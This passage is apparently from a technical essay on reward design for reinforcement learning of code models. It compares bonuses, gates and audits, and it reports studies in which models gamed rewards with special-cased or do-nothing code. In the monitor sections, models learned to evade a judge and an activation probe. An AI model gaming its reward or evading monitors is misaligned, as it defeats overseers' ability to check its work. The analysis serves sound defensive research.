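The table shows that a strong model can find many exploits, but not that blocking some caused the others. Tehrani and colleagues present the six exploits together, without dates or frequencies. The order was chosen for this table, and could suggest that requiring a kernel led GPT-5 to write one that is never called, and that requiring a call then led it to write one that does nothing. But the task already asked for a custom kernel, so GPT-5 could have written useless ones before any check existed.

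As a second defence, Tehrani and colleagues have GPT-5 judge the programs that pass the reachability check, using a description of the known exploits and a separate label for unfamiliar ones. After training, the model solved 77.0 per cent of 264 problems correctly at the first attempt, up from 43.7 per cent. As with Kevin, the model improved greatly even though some opportunities for gaming remained.

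Unlike special-casing, most of these exploits return the right answer on every input without doing the requested work, so hidden tests would not catch them. They support the claim that models find gaps in whatever a reward checks, but they don't help predict how hidden tests would affect special-casing.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model trained for coding and other tasks, describes using an agent to search the training environments for leaked solutions and other weaknesses. The developers fixed what the agent found and ran it again, until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. If every fix had opened another equally easy exploit, the search should not have ended. But the result is self-reported, and a model in training probably makes far more attempts than a single search agent does.

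### Overfitted patches in program repair

Researchers in automatic program repair met a similar problem before they used language models. Their tools searched for a patch that made a failing test suite pass, and many patches did so without fixing the bug. The researchers called such patches overfitted, and one remedy was to generate more tests. But without a correct version of the program, a tool may record the buggy program's output as the expected result.

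In the prime example, suppose the program being repaired tries divisors starting from 3 instead of 2. It counts 4 as prime, so it returns 7 for p(5) and fails that visible test. A tool then generates four tests from the program's current behaviour. Two are correct, p(1) = 2 and p(2) = 3, and two are wrong, p(3) = 4 and p(4) = 5.

| Patch | Visible tests passed | Generated tests passed |
|---|---|---|
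| Replace the program with the table program | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Add a guard that returns 11 for *n* = 5 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Start the divisors at 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

The generated tests lower the table program's score because it breaks existing behaviour, but they also favour the guard and penalise the real repair. Such tests can protect behaviour that was already right, but they give no independent information about behaviour that was wrong, so a model can still game the reward by adding a small guard. Tests based on a reference solution would require p(3) = 5 and p(4) = 7, and only the real repair would pass them.

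More recent repair agents write their own tests. In a search procedure that involved no training, Mohsin and colleagues ran the agent's test with and without the patch, and gave no credit if it passed both times. The full procedure fixed 52.8 per cent of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and 47.4 per cent when this check was left out. An added check can therefore improve the choice of patches even when the agent writes the test. This check would not reject the guard in the prime example, because the test p(5) = 11 fails before that patch and passes after it.

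### The missing experiment

A direct test of the argument would add coverage or mutation score to a solution writer's reward and count how often the model special-cases inputs. A narrow search found no published experiment that does this, though an obscure one may exist. The literature on these measures mostly concerns test writers. *PyTester* (2024), for example, compared rewards for valid syntax, coverage and both, and its test writer did best with both. The newer systems that Huang and colleagues list as rewarding coverage or killed mutants also write tests.

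The closest experiment is by Mohsin and colleagues, who compared reinforcement learning runs with the same starting checkpoint, tasks and amount of training. Adding a reward for the model's tests to the reward for its patches raised the share of issues resolved at the first attempt by 3.4 percentage points. A single reward for the quality of the whole test, based mainly on mutants, contributed 1.1 points, and credit for individual assertions added the other 2.3.

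The benefit depended on the weights. When Mohsin and colleagues lowered the weight on correct patches, the share of resolved issues fell from 43.0 to 38.9 per cent, but the precision of the model's tests (the share of accepted patches that were correct) rose from 41.7 to 43.2 per cent. Training effort shifted from writing repairs to judging them. This is a kind of displacement, but not from one exploit to another.

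Their comparison of mutant sources is also relevant:

| Source of mutants in training | Training tasks with every mutant killed | Fresh mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 100% | 66% |
| Fixed rules and a strong separate model | 88% | 85% |

The two columns measure different things, so the gap between them is not a rate of overfitting. But the run with the perfect training result did worse on fresh mutants. A measure can reach its maximum while the skill it is meant to track could still improve a lot, and harder mutants reduced that problem.

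None of these comparisons separates patches that special-case inputs from honest attempts that are wrong. Researchers could settle the question by training the same checkpoint with four rewards: visible tests alone, visible tests with coverage, visible tests with mutation score, and visible tests with hidden tests. Each run would need the same budget and several repetitions, and researchers would have to read or classify the programs as well as run audit tests on them. If the displacement argument is right, the coverage reward would make guards rarer and tables or other exploits more common, while the overall rate of exploits would barely change. Repeating the runs with a stronger model would show whether that rate falls when honest solutions are easier to find.

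## Bonus, gate or audit: three ways to use the same measure

Developers can use the same measure as a bonus, a gate or an audit. A bonus adds to the reward, so a high score on it can make up for a low score elsewhere. An output that fails a gate gets none of the reward that depends on it, however well it does otherwise. An audit doesn't affect the reward, and developers use it only to find out how good the outputs are. Coverage and mutation score can serve as audits, just as audit tests do.

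Suppose a model that writes tests earns 0.7 times the suite's coverage, plus 0.3 if the suite contains an assertion. One suite calls the function on many inputs and reaches 95 per cent coverage but contains no assertions. Another reaches only 50 per cent but compares every output with the correct value. The last column shows the reward if a suite earns its coverage only when it contains an assertion.

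| Suite | Coverage | Weighted sum | Coverage behind a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assertions | 95% | 0.665 | 0 |
| Exact values | 50% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Only `is not None` | 95% | 0.965 | 0.95 |

Under the weighted sum, the suite without assertions scores 0.015 higher than the suite that asserts exact values. In a GRPO group with two of each, this small difference gives the suites without assertions an advantage of +1 and the exact ones −1, and the gate reverses the signs. If assertions are only audited and the reward is whether the tests pass on the reference solution, all four suites get the same reward, so training favours neither kind, but developers can see that half of them check nothing.

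Giving assertions a larger weight than coverage would also correct the ranking, because no amount of coverage could then make up for a missing assertion. Mohsin and colleagues prioritized passing the hidden tests in a similar way. But when every suite in a group lacks assertions, the weighted sum still reinforces the suites with the highest coverage, whereas a gate gives them all 0 and the group produces no update.

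Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the program-search system AlphaEvolve, recommends all three roles. It warns that a search may concentrate on one term of a weighted sum, and suggests two or three trial runs to set the weights. A search may also produce programs that violate a constraint if violations only subtract points. If a larger penalty doesn't help, the guide recommends declaring those programs invalid regardless of score. It also tells users to validate the winning programs on held-out data. The guide offers no experiments, but its warnings are consistent with the calculations above.

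### Gates in two test writers

tomhu, in *RL4TG Qwen3 8B Direct GRPO*, a model card on the sharing site Hugging Face, describes a test writer for Java with a gate on coverage. An invalid test earns −1. A valid one earns

$$R = 0.4\,C_{\text{line}} + 0.6\,C_{\text{branch}} + M$$

where *M* is the mutation score. The test gets the two coverage terms only if it calls the target method, contains an assertion and passes a check on where its data comes from. The data check apparently requires the asserted value to come from the target method, which would rule out a test that calls the method and then asserts that `true` is true.

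A test with 90 per cent line coverage and 80 per cent branch coverage would earn 0.84 for coverage if it passed the gate and nothing for coverage if it didn't. An assertion that the method's result is not null could still pass all three checks, but it would earn little from the mutation term because it kills few mutants. The model card shows how to build such a gate but not how much the gate helps, because it doesn't compare this reward with an ungated version.

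*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a direct comparison. Its system, SCALF, trains a model to read a task and a faulty program and write one test that exposes the fault. The test gets one point if its expected output is correct and another if its input triggers the bug by making the faulty program and the reference solution give different outputs. A test in an invalid format loses a point.

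A second model, called a process reward model, also scores each step of the reasoning between 0 and 1. SCALF adds these scores only if the test meets both conditions. With the guarded prime program as the faulty one, three tests would earn:

| Test | Expected output correct | Triggers the bug | Points | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(1) = 2 | Yes | No | 1 | No |
| p(3) = 4 | No | Yes | 1 | No |
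| p(3) = 5 | Yes | Yes | 2 | Yes |

Gan and colleagues compared this gate with looser ones, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and 437 evaluation tasks from the CodeContests+ collection. The prediction correctness rate is the share of tests with a correct expected output, and the joint success rate is the share that also trigger the bug.

| Which tests get the process reward | Prediction correctness rate | Joint success rate |
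|---|---|---|
| None | 81.69% | 25.17% |
| All | 78.26% | 23.34% |
| Those that meet at least one condition | 80.32% | 24.03% |
| Those that meet both | 84.21% | 27.69% |

An ungated process reward did worse than no process reward. There were joint successes on 110 tasks with no process reward, 102 with the ungated reward and 121 with the strict gate. Gan and colleagues list a single random seed, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the order is what we would expect if the process scores were easy to game. In one example from the ungated run, the model kept the required section headings but wrote almost nothing under them.

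The process score adds at most one point, so it could not have lifted a half-successful test above a fully successful one. It could still do harm in groups without a full success, where an ungated process score affects which failures the update reinforces. The untrained model succeeded on 11 per cent of the evaluation tasks. At that rate, if all tasks were equally hard, 39 per cent of groups of eight would contain no successful test.

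### What a gate costs

A gate removes the signal from groups in which no output passes, and such groups may be common early in training. If one output in ten meets a condition, a group of 16 has an 81 per cent chance of containing at least one that does. If the gate adds a second, independent condition that is just as hard, the chance that at least one output meets both falls to 15 per cent.

RL4TG and SCALF both soften this problem by putting only part of the reward behind the gate. In RL4TG, a valid test without an assertion still earns a higher reward than an invalid one. In SCALF, a test that meets only one condition still earns a point. SCALF withholds the learned score, the part most open to gaming, from tests that fail the gate. Gan and colleagues list the lack of process rewards for failed attempts as a limitation.

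SCALF also has another way to train on some failed attempts, even if they earn no bonus. When a test triggers the bug but gives a wrong expected output, the system runs the reference solution to get the right output. It shows this output to a copy of the model, and trains the original, which hasn't seen it, to match the copy's predictions. Only about 8 to 12 per cent of attempts go through this procedure. Adding this procedure to ordinary GRPO without process rewards raised joint success from 25.17 to 28.38 per cent, slightly more than the gated process reward did. The full system reached 28.83 per cent.

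Another option is to start from a model that already passes the gate more often. FriendliAI, a hosting company, describes an RL4TG version that first learned to imitate a larger model and then trained with the same gated reward. FriendliAI does not explain the extra stage, but starting with better tests should leave fewer groups without a signal.

Each gate can also be gamed, because training can steer the model toward the easiest output that passes. For an assertion gate, the easiest output is an `is not None` check, and CGFT's model wrote trivial assertions of this kind when its reward included coverage. SCALF's gate is harder to pass with trivial output because its two conditions nearly define the task. Even the easiest input that exposes the fault is a useful test.

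### Penalties, screening and imperfect monitors

Designers can also base a penalty or a gate on a monitor, a detector that flags outputs as reward hacking. *Steering RL Training* (2025) compared two ways of using one by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems, with three seeds for each setup. The environment had a loophole that let the model define its own version of the function that ran the tests. This raises the same question as special-casing about how to use an imperfect detector, although the exploit is different.

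Without intervention, the model found the loophole in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps, and exploited it in 79 per cent of its responses after training. The untrained model almost never did. A penalty subtracted the reward for a correct solution from every flagged response. It works like a gate for successful hacks, which keep only the small reward for valid formatting. Screening removed flagged responses from the update. It is weaker than the penalty because it doesn't discourage the responses it removes.

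With a perfect monitor, both methods worked. Hacking stayed near zero with the penalty and reached 0.9 per cent with screening, and the models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. With imperfect monitors, hacking rose above 20 per cent in four screening runs but only one penalty run. However, screening did less damage to coding ability, and screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised models at the same monitor accuracy.

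Coding ability correlated with the monitor's accuracy under both methods, at 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. An inaccurate monitor penalises or discards honest work. But accuracy didn't reliably predict hacking. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was only 80 per cent accurate during training, yet none of its three penalty runs ended in hacking, while one of the three runs with a simulated 90 per cent accurate monitor ended in hacking.

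#### When hacking still pays

A short calculation shows how accurate a monitor must be. A correct solution earns 3 points and valid code 0.5. Let *a* be the monitor's accuracy on hacks and honest attempts alike, *k* the penalty, and *s* the share of honest attempts that solve the problem. A hack earns 3.5 − *ak* on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3*s* − (1 − *a*)*k*. Honest work pays better if

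$$k(2a - 1) > 3(1 - s)$$

With a penalty of 3 and a solve rate of 35 per cent, the monitor must be more than 82.5 per cent accurate. If the model solves 60 per cent of the problems, 70 per cent accuracy is enough. On problems that the model never solves, hacking earns more reward than honest attempts unless the monitor is perfect. A penalty of 4 would lower the required accuracy on those problems to 87.5 per cent, but it would also punish wrongly flagged honest attempts more severely.

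*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the coding experiment with ten seeds and 400 training steps instead of 200. Including easier problems reduced hacking, as the calculation suggests. Results for realistic monitors were much worse than before, with most runs still ending in hacking whether the penalty came from a probe or a language-model judge.

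Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by flipping correct labels at random. Those with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors whose accuracy before training was at least as high. A real monitor repeats the same kinds of mistake, so a model can learn to exploit them, which it can't do with random errors. When trained against the real monitors, the models learned to present hacks in ways that the judge tended to accept, and to change their internal activations so that the probe missed the hacks.

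There were signs of this in the earlier experiments, where monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points during training in runs that ended in hacking. The earlier probe may have held up better because its training examples came from the same coding environment, while Wong and colleagues' standard probe was trained on other data. When they trained a probe on examples from their own environment, it too suppressed hacking. But on new seeds the model's activations still shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores, so a low hacking rate doesn't guarantee that the monitor still works.

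### Keeping a measure out of the reward

Wong and colleagues could detect this evasion because they had correct labels that most of the training runs did not use. If the monitor had been their only source of information, fewer flags would have looked like less hacking. "Add, don't replace", an entry in *a quick list of reward hacking interventions*, reflects the same concern. It is about finding ways to train away bad behaviour without making it harder to notice. An audit does this by not rewarding the model for looking good on it.

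Developers still weaken an audit when they use it to choose between training runs. Suppose ten runs produce equally good models, each with a 60 per cent chance of solving any given problem. On 200 audit problems, a model's score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the ten will average about 65 per cent, 5 points above the model's true ability. With a hundred runs, the gap is almost 9 points. The gap is smaller if the runs tend to fail on the same problems.

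This loss is slow compared with the loss when the same tests are used in the reward. Choosing among ten runs reveals at most 3.3 bits about the audit suite. A training run that scores 256 programs at each of 200 steps can use 51,200 all-or-nothing results, each worth up to one bit. Developers can therefore compare a handful of runs on an audit suite without ruining it, but they need a second suite for the final estimate.

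FriendliAI's *RL4TG Qwen2.5 3B Coder7B Offline SFT GRPO* lists ten checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, from a single run, and which one is best depends on the measure. The checkpoint from step 60 wrote correct tests most often in a held-out evaluation, the one from step 70 had the highest branch coverage, and the final one came from step 98. A user who picks step 60 for its score can expect a somewhat lower score on new tasks, though the difference may be small because checkpoints from one run are similar.

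An audit suite also needs a different input generator from the hidden tests, or the four-divisor prime program will pass both.

### Fresh tests and mutants, and what they cost

Developers can replace a test suite or a pool of mutants once a model has adapted to it. They can move audit tests into the reward when they have new ones to replace them. Moving hidden tests from the reward to the audit doesn't make them independent again, because the model has already trained on their results. Replacing an entire audit suite makes older scores hard to compare with newer ones, so developers may want to keep one part fixed and renew the rest.

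Computing time is the main obstacle to using mutants. Huang and colleagues scored 61,440 suites in their main training run. Without their prepared pool of mutants, scoring would take about 110 seconds per suite, or 1,877 hours on one worker and almost 15 hours on 128. With the pool, it takes about 1 second per suite, so 128 workers would need 8 minutes.

Even after the main saving, running tests and mutants took about 60 per cent of the smallest model's 18 hours of training. That is 2.7 minutes for each step of 256 suites, far longer than one second per suite would suggest. Perhaps a few slow suites held up each step, or the one-second figure leaves out some of the work.

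Refreshing the mutants would add back only part of the time saved, because the eight suites in a GRPO group test the same function and can share one new pool. If preparation accounts for the 109 seconds saved, a new pool each time adds about 14 seconds per suite. But new mutants from the same operators may not help much, because the model can still learn which kinds of change to expect. Mutants from a different source, such as the separate model that Mohsin and colleagues added, are more promising.

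RL4TG saves time by scoring each test on at most three mutants, which makes the scores noisy. If the system draws mutants separately for each test, two tests that both kill half of all mutants get different scores 69 per cent of the time. Using the same three mutants for every test in the group would make the comparison fairer without extra computation.

### Choosing a role for each measure

A measure works well as a bonus when a model can raise it only by doing something useful. Masud and colleagues recommend execution results as the primary reward for test generation and fuzzing, with coverage added when exploration matters, as in fuzzing. Mutation score also works as a bonus for a test writer if somebody else supplies the program and the tests pass on it. The gains of MIST-RL and Ockhamareto came from rewards of this kind.

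A gate suits a condition that every good output meets and that the model already meets fairly often. This could be a correct expected output for a test writer, or passing the hidden tests for a solution writer, once developers have checked those tests against a known-correct solution. SCALF provides the best evidence for gating, but it concerns a learned score in a test writer's reward, so applying the result to hidden tests is an inference. If the model rarely passes, a dominant weight on passing, like the one Mohsin and colleagues used, still ranks correct programs highest and lets the model learn from failed ones.

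Coverage and mutation score are better as audits when they measure the solution writer's own program, since the table program scored at least as well as the general one on both. If neither is rewarded, the model has no incentive to pad the program or delete its fallback, and low coverage can still point a reviewer to code that no test has reached. A monitor with predictable errors is also safer as an audit, because models often learned to evade the monitors that Wong and colleagues put into the reward.
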